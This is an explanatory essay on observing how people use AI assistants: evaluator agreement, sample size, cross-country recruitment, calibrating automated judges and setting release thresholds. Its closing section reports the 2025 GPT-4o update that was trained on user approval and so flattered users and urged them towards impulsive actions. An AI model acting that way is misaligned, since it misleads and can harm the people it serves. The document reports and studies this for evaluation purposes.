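agreement = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

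In *Is What You See What You Get?*, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues had four evaluators watch 16 videos of people booking a flight. One evaluator found 14 problems and another found 17. Ten problems were on both lists, so the two agreed on 10 of 21 different problems, or 48%. The average agreement across all six pairs of evaluators was 41%.

Hertzum and Jacobsen's review *The evaluator effect* (2003) covers eleven studies of think-aloud tests and expert inspections, in which average agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Experienced evaluators disagree too. In *What you get is what you see* (2014), Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen gave recordings of five users to 19 experienced professionals. Nine of them analysed moderated sessions, and each reported on average a third of the problems the nine found in total. Of the problems that several of them reported, 24% were rated critical by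 one person and minor by another.

Hertzum and Jacobsen blame vague goals, vague procedures and vague definitions of a problem. Evaluators' expectations probably contribute as well. For *What Do Usability Evaluators Do in Practice?*, Nørgaard and Hornbæk (2006) sat in on 14 think-aloud sessions at seven Danish companies. In eight, the evaluators were looking for problems they already knew about. "Now, I am just looking for ammunition", one said. A team that does this will confirm the problems it expected and may miss others.

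Some of the disagreement between observers comes from how their lists are compared. If one observer writes "the answer was too long" and another writes "she missed the line about fluids", somebody has to decide whether these are the same problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators, and then ten experts, match up the problems from the novices' tests. Agreement was about 40%, but people fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar. The 20% and 46% in the original experiment would have been different if somebody else had done the matching, though matching probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

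A developer should account for failures the observer misses when calculating the sample size. If a failure happens in 31% of sessions and the observer overlooks it half the time at random, the observer will notice it in only 15.5% of sessions, and the chance of catching it at least once in five sessions falls from 84% to 57%. More sessions can make up for random lapses, but not for gaps in the observer's knowledge. An observer who doesn't know that milk isn't a clear fluid will miss that mistake every time, so a second observer with different knowledge would be more useful than another ten participants.

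### Observers compared with raters

These figures measure something different from the agreement among people who rate answers, which is often 70% to 90%, so the gap doesn't show that observation is much less reliable. MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* explains that kappa doesn't suit lists of problems, because the cells of the table have a different meaning when people are discovering things instead of classifying them. In particular, nobody can count the problems that both observers missed.

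Any-two agreement does work for raters if it is calculated only from the failures they report. The two invented raters with a kappa of 0.48 agreed on 85% of all answers, but of the 25 answers that at least one of them called "not helpful", they agreed on only 10. Their any-two agreement on failures is therefore 40%, almost the same as for the evaluators who watched people book flights.

Observers still have a harder job than raters, who judge an answer already on the screen. An observer has to notice something in an hour of behaviour before anyone can agree or disagree about it.

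Developers usually average raters' scores or take the majority's choice, while researchers usually pool observers' lists. Pooling keeps what only one observer noticed, along with that observer's mistakes. Sauro and colleagues had 61 distinct items after merging their evaluators' lists, and threw out 23 as suggestions or observations that weren't problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen recommend using several evaluators, but somebody then has to check the evaluators' reports against the recordings.

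### Saturation and its critics

Researchers who do interviews or ethnography seldom use the discovery formula to choose a sample size. They more often aim for saturation, the point at which new interviews or visits produce little or no new information. Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced a version of this idea in 1967 for building theories from field data, and other researchers turned it into a general rule for when to stop.

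Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, review the evidence on how soon this happens. In 60 interviews with sex workers in West Africa, the first six produced 70% of the 114 themes and the first 12 produced 92%. In another study they describe, six people were almost certain to reveal a theme that 55% of the population shared. The discovery formula gives the same result (1 − 0.45^6 = 0.99) and, as before, a sample this small is likely to miss anything rare.

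Guest and colleagues point out that if the themes found in the complete set of interviews count as 100%, every study reaches 100% by its last interview, however much it missed. They propose dividing the number of new themes in later interviews by the number found in the first few. Suppose the first four sessions with an assistant reveal 20 kinds of failure and the next two reveal one more. The new information is 1/20, or 5%, which meets the looser of their two thresholds, so the researcher could stop. But a failure that affects one user in ten has a 53% chance (0.9^6) of not occurring in any of the six sessions. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that meeting a threshold doesn't guarantee saturation.

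Braun and Clarke make a more basic objection in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, arguing that themes are interpretations a researcher makes, not a fixed set of things in the data that somebody could finish collecting. On this view there is always more to find, and researchers have to judge how many interviews are right without being able to settle the number completely in advance. Braun and Clarke also suspect that many researchers invoke saturation mainly to reassure reviewers, and they point to papers that cite the West African study to justify stopping at 12 interviews.

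Their objection matters little for something any observer could count, like a frozen browser, but it matters more when the question is why people stopped trusting an assistant. Braun and Clarke describe a study by Hennink and colleagues in which nine interviews were enough to list the common issues, but the rarer, more abstract ones took 16 to 24 interviews to understand fully, or were never fully understood. After nine sessions, a developer could easily have a long, stable list of symptoms and still not know what to fix.

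Field observation of assistants probably needs more sessions than these interview studies did. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* suggests that studies with less structured interviews may require larger samples, and a visit in which people do what they would have done anyway has very little structure. A new model can also introduce failures that no earlier session could have shown, so saturation reached with one model may not hold for the next.

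### Two meanings of "generalise"

People who ask whether a finding generalises may want to know how common it is in a population. Estimating that rate from a sample is called statistical generalisation. In Shome and colleagues' study of AI agents, 14 of the 31 participants (45%) ran into an operational error, with a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 62%. The interval accounts only for chance, and not for the participants' lack of experience with agents or the researchers' choice of tasks. Observing 3,000 similar volunteers would make the interval much narrower, but the sample would be no more representative of the population.

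People may instead want to know whether the same thing would happen elsewhere, and why. Analytic generalisation, a term Robert Yin introduced for case studies, means using a case to show that a mechanism exists and to work out the conditions under which it operates. The woman with the hospital letter misunderstood because "clear fluids" has a technical meaning but looks like ordinary English. She had no reason to look it up, and nothing in the answer conflicted with what she believed. She then thanked the assistant, so it had no reason to correct her.

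Each part of this explanation leads to a prediction. Other instructions that look ordinary but have technical meanings should cause the same trouble, and obviously technical words should cause less, because people will ask about them. Nurses shouldn't make the mistake, and carers shouldn't make it if the answer adds "no milk, even in tea". To test these predictions, a researcher would choose participants and wordings that differ in the relevant ways, and wouldn't need a random sample of users. If a nurse did make the mistake, the explanation would need changing, and the developer might never have discovered that by observing another 50 similar carers.

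Suchman's photocopier study had too few participants to estimate how many Xerox customers got stuck. But it described a machine that detects only some of what its user does, and other researchers can look for the same condition in systems that didn't exist in 1985.

Neither kind of generalisation can replace the other, because a rate of 45% doesn't explain what went wrong, and even a convincing explanation doesn't show how many people it applies to.

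### Are small studies just anecdotes?

An engineer could reasonably object that 12 sessions provide only anecdotes. With a billion users, almost any failure will happen to somebody, so a team that fixes the failures an observer happened to see may neglect others that affect far more people.

Seeing a failure doesn't show that it is common. Suppose an assistant has 500 different failures, each affecting one user in a thousand. Twelve participants would run into about six of them. All six would look like discoveries, but another 12 people would probably run into a different six.

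The engineer is right about rates. If one of 12 participants has a problem, the 95% confidence interval for the share of users who have it runs from 0.2% to 38%, which is too wide for setting priorities. Even that interval is valid only if the researchers decided to count that problem before they saw it.

But developers also rely on claims that a single case can refute. If a team believes that users always notice when an agent stops to ask for a password, one user who doesn't notice proves them wrong. The woman's session, if it were real, would refute the belief that a user who says "perfect, thank you" has understood. A thousand sessions without a failure couldn't prove either belief. They would only show that the failure rate was probably below 0.3%.

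The case has to be well understood, because an observer can be mistaken about what happened. Some of Sauro and colleagues' evaluators listed things that had confused them personally, although no participant had mentioned being confused. An observer's memory of a visit is therefore much weaker evidence than a recording that a second observer interprets the same way. The evidence is stronger still if the participant confirms the interpretation, or if the failure happens again when another person tries the same task.

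A single counterexample disproves the claim that a failure never happens, but most engineers would claim only that it is rare. To check that, they have to count failures, for example with an automated judge whose errors they have measured. They might not have known what to count before the session, but now they could search the logs for medical instructions containing technical terms that look like ordinary words, and ask some of the users who said thanks what they thought the terms meant.

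## Recruiting and observing people in several countries

The mistake about tea with milk depends on an English phrase, "clear fluids". A carer in Nairobi or Lucknow might read her mother's hospital letter in another language, on a phone she shares with her family, and have problems that a developer would not see in any London session. To find those problems, the developer has to recruit people like her and use a method that works with them. Comparing the results with those from London is even harder.

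### Who researchers can reach

Many researchers recruit through online panels, companies that keep lists of people willing to take part in paid studies. Prolific, one of the best known, accepts residents of 36 countries, but not of India or any African country. When Seshadri and colleagues tested a customer-service agent with people in four countries, they used Prolific where they could. It was scarcely available in Nigeria, so there they had to use snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know.

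They also report recruiting Indians and Kenyans mainly through Prolific, which doesn't fit the list of supported countries. Prolific's coverage may have changed, or some participants may have been living abroad, since it accepts people from anywhere who live in a supported country. Where participants live matters for field observation, because someone who grew up in Kenya and lives in Leeds may still write Kenyan English but deals with British hospitals.

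Snowball sampling reaches people whom no panel lists, but friends tend to be alike, so the formula for correlated judges applies to them too. Suppose 40 people join in eight groups of five friends, and results within a group have an average correlation of 0.2. Each group counts as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 2.8 independent people, and the whole sample as about 22. Snowball sampling can also create apparent differences between countries. Seshadri and colleagues' Nigerian participants asked questions in 4.3% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for all participants. The difference could reflect how Nigerians in general talk to an agent, or only how this group of acquaintances does.

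All the participants described their English as at least proficient, and those outside the United States were between 18 and 34. The results may not apply to older people or to anyone who would rather use Swahili or Hindi.

Equipment narrows the sample further. A recorded video call needs a decent phone and can use up a prepaid data bundle. The researcher can lend participants a phone, but a fast phone hides some of the failures they would have at home. The same problem arises in *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on the device itself. The paper reports the assistant's speed only on an expensive tablet and acknowledges that the cheaper devices likely in the field will be slower.

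Even people a panel can reach often refuse to be recorded. Sauro and Lewis report that across four online studies with 314 people, 50% dropped out when asked to think aloud, compared with 19% when asked only to share their screen. Young people were more likely to refuse. About 64% of those who declined were 34 or younger, compared with 39% of those who completed a study.

Willingness to be recorded can also differ between countries that share a language. According to MeasuringU's *What percentage of users are willing to participate in a TA study?*, 49% of 1,116 Americans were willing to share their microphone, compared with 37% of 100 Britons. Only 36% of the whole group would share a webcam. Many people who were willing never turned up, so about 9% of those invited supplied a usable recording when the study took place weeks later, and about 18% when it began immediately.

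### Payment, false locations and AI-written answers

Prolific requires researchers to pay at least $8 an hour and recommends $12. Seshadri and colleagues paid the same in every country. This treats participants equally, but the same sum is worth much more in some places, and a person who badly needs it may not feel free to quit the study. Adjusting the payment to local wages reduces that pressure, but then a Kenyan earns less than a Briton for the same work.

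Payment also gives people a reason to lie about where they live. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, by Leib Litman, who cofounded a recruitment company. Litman's team showed pictures to workers with a history of poor answers. For objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, 96% of these workers gave the Indian name ("brinjal"). The team concluded that they were probably in India. It also invited suspicious respondents to video interviews, a check that a live observed session already includes.

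Some participants now have an AI write their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people in the United States a survey about drones and privacy and recorded what they typed and pasted. Fewer than 10% of people on Prolific appeared to have used a language model for a written answer, compared with more than 80% on Mechanical Turk.

Other estimates are lower. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built its detector, and political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test it. In a 2026 preprint that the Association for Psychological Science also cites, respondents failed tests for AI 6% of the time on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk, compared with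 about 2% for verified humans.

The estimates differ partly because the researchers were looking for different things. Xu and Malkin counted anyone who seemed to have had help with one answer, whereas Prolific validated its detector on surveys that a chatbot had completed entirely. Mechanical Turk does worst in all three. None of these figures measures how often people in India or Kenya use AI to answer surveys, and they could soon be out of date. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the quality checks he gave it.

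A written diary is almost as easy to fake as a survey, but a live session is much harder. Earlier research that Xu and Malkin review found that AI-written answers were more positive and less varied than people's own, so a diary written by an assistant would tend to hide the assistant's failures. Asking people not to use AI may help. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked appeared to use it, but fewer than five of the 50 in the comparison group did, so the evidence is weak. Short phone calls are probably safer than written diaries, and they also suit people who find writing difficult.

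### Whether thinking aloud works the same way everywhere

People who agree to think aloud may still say little, and how much they say can depend on the method. In *Evaluation Methods and Cultural Differences*, Oyugi, Dunckley and Smith (2008) compared 15 British and 15 Indian users of two websites, one from each country. All 30 lived in the UK, but the researchers chose Indians whose questionnaire answers showed that they had adopted little of British culture. The same Indian evaluator ran every session in English. The table gives the number of useful remarks about usability from each group of five people.

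| Method | UK users | Indian users | Indian total as a share of UK total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview after use | 82 | 67 | 82% |
| Thinking aloud | 144 | 130 | 90% |
| Thinking aloud with probing questions | 258 | 171 | 66% |

Two totals contain small errors. The averages in the same paper imply 146 where it prints 144, and 65 where it prints 67.

When each method was tested separately, only the gap with probing was statistically significant. That doesn't prove that probing caused the gap, because the test of whether the gap varied with the method narrowly missed significance (p = 0.067). Probing also drew more from the Indian users than either of the other methods did, so a developer who stopped using it in India would learn less. The difference in totals doesn't show that Indian users had a third less trouble with the websites.

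Oyugi and colleagues then tried more structured probing in Kenya and the UK, with five people in each country. Participants used a blog that a rural Kenyan community group had requested to attract donors. A Kenyan evaluator who knew British culture well asked questions at each stage, such as "How would you recognise any mistakes?" The paper's analysis of variance implies that users in the UK gave an average of about 196 items of information each, compared with about 15 in Kenya.

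The Kenyan participants complained that she was asking the same question seven ways. They became so annoyed that she dropped that set of questions, which may account for part of the gap. She also felt that they saw the session as a test and every unfinished task as a personal failure, whereas the British participants blamed the website. The same reaction would be a serious problem in a study of assistants, because participants who blame themselves for a confusing answer may say they understood it.

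An interviewer from the participant's own culture might help. In *Culture and International Usability Testing*, Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones had 16 Indian graduate students at an American university evaluate a charity's website. Half spoke to an Indian interviewer and half to an American. The researchers deliberately added faults to the site, including inconsistent menus and a background in saffron, a colour with religious meaning that also appears in India's flag.

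Students told the Indian interviewer about more problems and gave the American a more favourable rating of the same site. When discussing its colours, several mentioned the Indian flag to the Indian interviewer. With the American, they mostly called the colour orange or said the colours were good, so a developer relying on the American's notes would not have learned that the colour meant anything.

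But there was only one interviewer of each nationality, so the difference could have come from their personalities. The Indian interviewer also talked with students about their home states and local Indian events, which may have put them at ease. Oyugi and colleagues argue that matching the interviewer to the participant doesn't solve the problem, since their Indian and Kenyan evaluators still got less from their compatriots than from British users. The two findings are compatible, because a local interviewer may get more from Indian participants than a foreign one would, but still less than she would from British participants.

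### What usability companies do in three countries

Professionals in different countries also run sessions differently. In *Cultural Usability Tests* (2007), Clemmensen, Shi and colleagues observed 52 hours of think-aloud testing at seven companies in Denmark, China and India.

In the Indian sessions, moderators gestured a lot and often reminded people to talk. One manager wanted the participant to act as the teacher and the moderator as the student. Moderators said that age and gender were unimportant with city dwellers, but that a senior moderator could frighten a young person from a traditional background. For a woman from a traditional family, the company needed either a female moderator or a male relative in the room. A female moderator seems much better when the subject is private, because a woman may not want to discuss her health in front of her brother.

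Participants in China often worked in silence and explained themselves afterwards. When one participant said nothing for perhaps more than a minute, the moderator made a note and did not prompt him. The session was becoming a retrospective one, though an observer trained to say "keep talking" might have thought it was failing.

The Danish sessions also departed from textbook practice. Moderators asked for opinions for most of the two hours and gave people a specific task only towards the end. Clients watching through a one-way screen praised participants who resembled them and made offensive remarks about an older woman. Such observers may dismiss a real failure because they don't identify with the person who experienced it.

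According to Oyugi and colleagues, Apala Chavan developed the "Bollywood method" because in many Asian countries it is impolite to tell people that their design is poor. Participants are given a task set in a dramatic story in the style of a Bollywood film, which is meant to reduce their inhibitions. To test an assistant, the story might be that a wedding starts in an hour, the groom has vanished and the user has to find him a flight home. The urgency gives participants a good reason to complain about a useless answer. Oyugi and colleagues offer no evidence of how well the method works. It may reveal badly worded answers, but because the emergency isn't the participants' own, it won't show what they need from an assistant in everyday life.

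### Small studies and national stereotypes

These studies are weak evidence about Indians, Kenyans or any other nationality as a whole, because they are small, they predate ChatGPT by well over a decade, and most of them tested websites. Clemmensen and colleagues advised repeating tests in China after five years because users there were changing so quickly.

The usual explanation for the results is less well supported than the results themselves. Oyugi and colleagues tentatively attribute the results to dimensions of national culture from Geert Hofstede's surveys of IBM employees in 1968 and 1972. On "power distance", which concerns how far people depend on and defer to their superiors, the UK scores 35 and India 77. They use a score of 64 for Kenya, but it also covers Ethiopia, Tanzania and Zambia. Clemmensen, Hertzum and colleagues (2009) use even broader groups in *Cultural Cognition in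 Usability Evaluation*. They contrast "Westerners" with "Easterners", by which they mean people from China and countries heavily influenced by its culture, so their comparison leaves out India and Kenya.

Individuals vary too much for such labels to be a safe guide. When Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones measured power distance in 25 Indian students, six of them scored low. In Oyugi and colleagues' British and Indian groups, each person made between 30 and 66 useful remarks when probed. Some of the differences also have simpler explanations. Kenyan participants with little computer experience found the tasks harder than similarly inexperienced people in the UK, perhaps because the Kenyans had fewer computers around them. Some Chinese participants told Clemmensen and colleagues that people in Beijing were used to being interviewed.

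Developers can act on these findings without a theory of national character. They only need to know that a session can reveal more with some people than with others. A few pilot sessions in each place, some with probing and some without, will guide them better than Hofstede's scores.

### When findings can be compared

The number of failures that researchers record depends on how many happen and how many the sessions reveal:

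recorded failures = actual failures × share revealed

Suppose an assistant fails 30 out of 100 carers in each of two countries. If the sessions reveal 80% of the failures in one country and 50% in the other, researchers will record 24 failures in the first and 15 in the second. They will wrongly conclude that the assistant works better in the second country.

A researcher can check for this by planting a fault, as Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones did. For example, the researcher could show every participant a prepared answer that gives a different appointment time from the hospital letter, count how many point out the error, and then ask everyone when the appointment is. People who give the right time but didn't mention the error noticed it and kept quiet, perhaps out of politeness. The fault must be harmless, and the researcher should explain it before leaving.

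Translation can remove what a study is meant to test. A careful translator might turn "clear fluids" into "liquids you can see through", and then no reader would mistakenly think that milky tea is allowed. Translating the text back into English, a common check, would make the change look like an improvement. Starting from a real hospital letter in each language is therefore better than translating a British one. Speakers of each language should also look for failures in the original recording before anyone translates it.

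Many people routinely mix languages, which is called **code-switching**. They may type in English and talk to themselves in Hindi, for example. Oyugi and colleagues ran all their sessions in English because their participants used it for business. According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, putting a thought into another language takes extra work, so it should at least slow people down. Researchers should let participants use whatever mixture they like, both with the assistant and when thinking aloud.

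Shared phones make it unclear who the user is. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may answer a daughter as if she were her father. She may also avoid asking questions she doesn't want him to read. A log would show one account with varied interests, so researchers need to count people rather than accounts and ask who else uses the phone.

Help can also fail when one person types for another. If a grandson turns his grandmother's description of her pain into a short English question, the assistant may answer the question well without helping her. The observer should note who needed the answer, who typed, who read the reply and who acted on it. The conversation between the helper and the person being helped is also useful evidence, like the talk between pairs at the photocopier in Suchman's study.

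Reviewers in different places may also disagree about what counts as a serious failure. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of medical triage chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India, which decide how urgently someone needs care. In one Kenyan test, the chatbot sent a case of vaginal bleeding for a clinician's review when it should have treated the case as an emergency. The evaluation team scored this as one level too low, but the Kenyan clinical lead called it a miss. If each country's team used its own standard, a table of serious failures by country would partly reflect differences between the teams.

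### Consent and data law

Participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study consented by reading the instructions online and choosing to continue. That is reasonable for pretend shopping but not for a home visit, where the researcher should explain the study aloud in the person's own language and ask relatives before recording them. If a husband or father gives permission, the researcher still has to ask the woman herself, preferably when he is out of the room. A screen recording of a shared phone can also capture messages from people who have not consented.

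Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 and the Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 set different rules on consent and on sending personal data abroad. Kenya's act treats health information as sensitive. A developer should have a local lawyer check the plan before recruiting anyone. In all three countries, the developer can lower the risk by keeping recordings in the country, where local staff can analyse them, and exporting only notes without names.

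### Working with local organisations

Local organisations can reach people who aren't on any panel, and they know which questions matter. The largest recent example is Samiksha, which the Indian data company Karya launched in 2025 with Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Karya reports collecting more than 20,000 real queries from community members. Microsoft says the project covers 11 languages and includes 100,000 human evaluations. An earlier project, Pariksha, included 90,000 human evaluations of 29 models.

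The Samiksha team consulted five Indian organisations, including ARMMAN and Khushi Baby, for its work on health chatbots (*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, 2025). The researchers' own institution and Karya both approved the study. Karya also lists a project with Anthropic to evaluate conversational AI in Indian agriculture and law.

Samiksha takes its queries from the people concerned and uses raters who know their languages, which corrects two weaknesses of ordinary rating. But it still produces ratings, which don't show what somebody did with an answer about a sick child. The work in the Nairobi clinics came closer to showing this because it tracked the advice through to treatment.

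Other projects still lack this step. *SIM-UT* based its simulated patients on real conversations and had local teams check them, but still considers live monitoring necessary. The Zanzibar assistant has had no field study, and *MAM-AI* calls the missing study with nurse-midwives the most important gap. The assistant's developers tested it only in English, although people there speak Swahili, and relied on automated judges.

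### A recruitment plan for three countries

Suppose a developer wants to know how an assistant fails people who look after a sick relative in the UK, India and Kenya. It could observe 16 carers in each country. If a failure affects one carer in ten, the chance that it affects at least one of those observed is 81% in each country and over 99% across all three.

| | UK | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
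| First eight carers | Through a hospital or carers' charity | Through a hospital or health charity | Through a hospital or health charity |
| Other eight carers | Online panel | Local recruiter, half in a city and half in villages | Local recruiter, half in a city and half in villages |
| Languages | English | Hindi, English or both | Swahili, English or both |
| Researchers | Two, both local | Two, both local | Two, both local |

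Recruiting half of each sample through health organisations gives the developer three groups that joined in roughly the same way. If it used a panel in the UK and acquaintances in Kenya, it couldn't tell whether a difference came from the country or the recruitment method. The other half brings in people who aren't in touch with a hospital or charity. The local recruiter should take no more than two people from any one circle of friends. In every country, at least five of the 16 participants should be under 35 and at least five over 55.

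The British panel will need the most invitations. According to MeasuringU, 37% of Britons are willing to share their microphone, about a quarter of willing people complete a study weeks later, and 78% of those provide a usable recording. At those rates, 7.2% of the people invited would provide one, so the developer would need to invite about 110 carers to get eight usable recordings. The figures come from sessions without a researcher present, so the real number could be quite different.

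At $12 an hour, a 75-minute session costs $15 per person, or $720 for all 48. The developer should also pay for data, travel and someone to sit with the relative, because otherwise the busiest carers will decline. If a local partner thinks $15 would put pressure on poor families to take part, it can suggest a different sum before recruitment begins.

At least one of the two researchers in each country should be a woman, and participants should be able to ask for her. Apart from such requests, each researcher sees half of the people from each recruitment route, which shows how much the findings depend on the interviewer. The researchers first run two pilot sessions in each country to test the instructions, and don't count these among the 16.

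In the session, the carer first uses her own phone, if she has one, to look up something she needs to know that week. She then reads a prepared answer about a local hospital letter, and the answer deliberately gives the wrong appointment time. During both tasks, the researcher only reminds her to talk, and asks probing questions afterwards. Everyone also shows or describes what the patient may eat and drink before the operation, which tests understanding even in someone who has hardly spoken. The researcher corrects any mistakes before leaving and phones a week later to ask what happened.

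Two people who speak the language review each recording. The three teams then exchange four recordings each, with translations, and rate how serious the failures are without seeing the original ratings. If the Kenyan and British teams disagree about the same recording, they need to agree on a definition before anyone compares totals. Even then, 16 people are too few to rank the countries, because a difference between 8 failures in one and 4 in another could easily be chance.

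## Building field observation into a developer's evaluations

Observing 48 carers would give a developer many hours of recordings and a list of failures. The people who decide whether a new version of the assistant is ready mostly look at test scores, so somebody has to turn what happened at a kitchen table into something the team can measure. One workable routine has eight steps:

1. Choose participants from the usage logs and from groups the logs miss.
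2. Observe them, and find out later what happened to their tasks.
3. Have two people code the failures independently.
4. Rewrite each failure as a test case or a rubric item.
5. Check the automated judge against the observed outcomes.
6. Estimate how common failures are in a random sample of conversations.
7. Set a threshold for release before seeing the results.
8. Observe again after the release.

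### From the logs to a list of failures

Usage logs show what people ask about, which languages they use and which conversations contain repeated requests or end abruptly. A developer could recruit some participants at random from recent users and others from conversations that an automated judge has flagged. The random group is important because it can include people whose problems the judge is unable to detect.

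Charities, employers and local recruiters can find people who are missing from the logs, such as those who never tried the assistant or who rely on a relative to type for them. The developer can also write to people who stopped using the assistant, since they may have left because it failed to help them.

The sessions can follow the methods described earlier, but they don't provide enough outcomes on their own. Each participant could therefore also keep a diary of about ten uses, and a researcher could phone to ask what happened after each one. The researcher should ask what the person did rather than how it went, because the woman with the hospital letter would also have said "it went fine."

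Two coders then review the material without seeing each other's notes, because observers of the same session often report different problems. For each failure, they record what the person needed, what the assistant did, what happened afterwards and where the evidence is. They also need the option to answer "can't tell". When they disagree, they return to the recording, and a failure that only one of them noticed stays on the list if the recording supports it.

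### Turning a failure into a test

For the hospital letter, the test case would be an invented letter with the same wording, followed by the woman's request for a shorter answer about food and drink. The rubric item could be "The answer makes clear that milk, including milk in tea, is not allowed." The developer should also write variants with other instructions that look like ordinary English, such as "take on an empty stomach", and keep some of these variants secret from the people who train the model.

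This test checks what the answer says, but the failure was in what the reader understood. Before adopting the rubric item, the developer could randomly assign carers to read either the old answer or one that mentions milk, then ask them what the patient may drink. If both groups make the same mistakes, the item is measuring the wrong thing.

Some failures call for a different kind of test, or for no test of the model at all:

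| What the observer saw | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| A carer thinks milky tea is a clear fluid | Add a rubric item about explaining technical terms |
| A traveller doesn't mention her flight | Add a test in which a simulated user mentions the flight only if asked |
| A user accepts a wrong figure that an expert would question | Have an expert write a factual check |
| A user makes lunch while an agent waits for a password | Change how the agent notifies people |
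| A clinician writes notes after the patient has left | Change the training or the timing of the advice |

The developer should run each new test on the answer that caused the original failure, to make sure the test can fail. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which 67 automated checks had passed for months even though they contained no working code. Wu discovered this after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught.

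### Correcting the judge's count

To learn how common failures are, a developer can have an automated judge read a random sample of conversations. The judge will miss some failures and flag some successes, so the share it flags is not the failure rate. The observed cases show how often it makes each kind of mistake.

Suppose the diaries and sessions supply 350 uses with known outcomes, 50 of them failures. The judge reads the transcripts and flags 20 of the 50 failures, so its sensitivity, the share of failures it flags, is 0.40. It leaves 291 of the 300 successes unflagged, so its specificity is 0.97. As with any calibration, the developer must not have used these cases to write the judge's rubric.

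If p is the true failure rate, the judge flags

flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 8% of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, then

p = (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.37 ≈ 13.5%

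About 1,350 of the 10,000 conversations failed. The judge flagged roughly 540 of those and missed 810, and it also flagged about 260 that had gone well. A developer who reported the 8% of conversations the judge flagged as the failure rate would have understated the true rate by about 40%.

The correction works even if nothing in the text reveals some of the failures. It estimates how many the judge missed without identifying them.

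The 13.5% is less precise than it looks. Its approximate standard error is

SE ≈ √[a(1 − a)/n + p²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²c(1 − c)/n₀] / (s + c − 1)

where a is the flagged rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge read n conversations from the logs, and its error rates come from n₁ observed failures and n₀ observed successes. With 10,000, 50 and 300 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 20%. Having the judge read a million conversations would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 350 observed cases. Doubling those would narrow the interval to about 9% to 18%. The real intervals would be wider, since ten uses by the same person resemble each other.

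The calculation also assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on the logs as on the observed cases. If most participants asked about health and most of the logs concern programming, the developer should estimate the judge's errors separately for each topic.

This method can't measure rare failures. If the specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, the estimate would drop from 13.5% to 8.6%, so a two-point error in specificity would hide a failure that affects one conversation in a thousand. For rare failures, people have to check the flagged conversations themselves.

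### Setting a threshold

Before a full release, a developer can give the new version to a small share of users and run the same judge on their conversations. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, then

change in failure rate = change in flagged rate / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A rise in the flagged rate from 8% to 9% would mean the failure rate rose by 1 / 0.37, or about 2.7 percentage points. With 10,000 conversations per version, and assuming the judge's error rates are known, the 95% interval for that rise is 0.6 to 4.8 points. The developer might decide in advance to hold back any version whose estimated failure rate is more than two points above the current version's. It would need a stricter rule for severe failures, such as stopping the release if a known one recurs.

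The assumption that the judge has the same error rates on both versions can fail in a way that makes a worse version look better. Suppose the new version writes more persuasively, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 0.40 to 0.30, while the true failure rate rises from 13.5% to 16%. The judge would then flag only 7.3% of the new version's conversations, fewer than for the old version.

Observing people again in the first weeks after a release lets the developer use their outcomes to recalculate the judge's errors. Returning participants can show whether a fix worked for them, while new participants are more likely to run into problems nobody has coded yet.

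### The GPT-4o rollback

A release rule also has to cover qualitative evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI had scored the model on sets of test prompts and run safety tests. Experienced staff had also chatted with it, which the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

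The update's test scores generally looked good, and users seemed to like it. Some staff testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

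OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The favourable A/B test is less surprising because the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the test relied partly on the same kind of ratings. Training had rewarded the model for earning approval, so approval was likely to rise whether or not the answers helped people more. OpenAI believes that this signal and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

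Afterwards, OpenAI committed to treating problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and give direct feedback.

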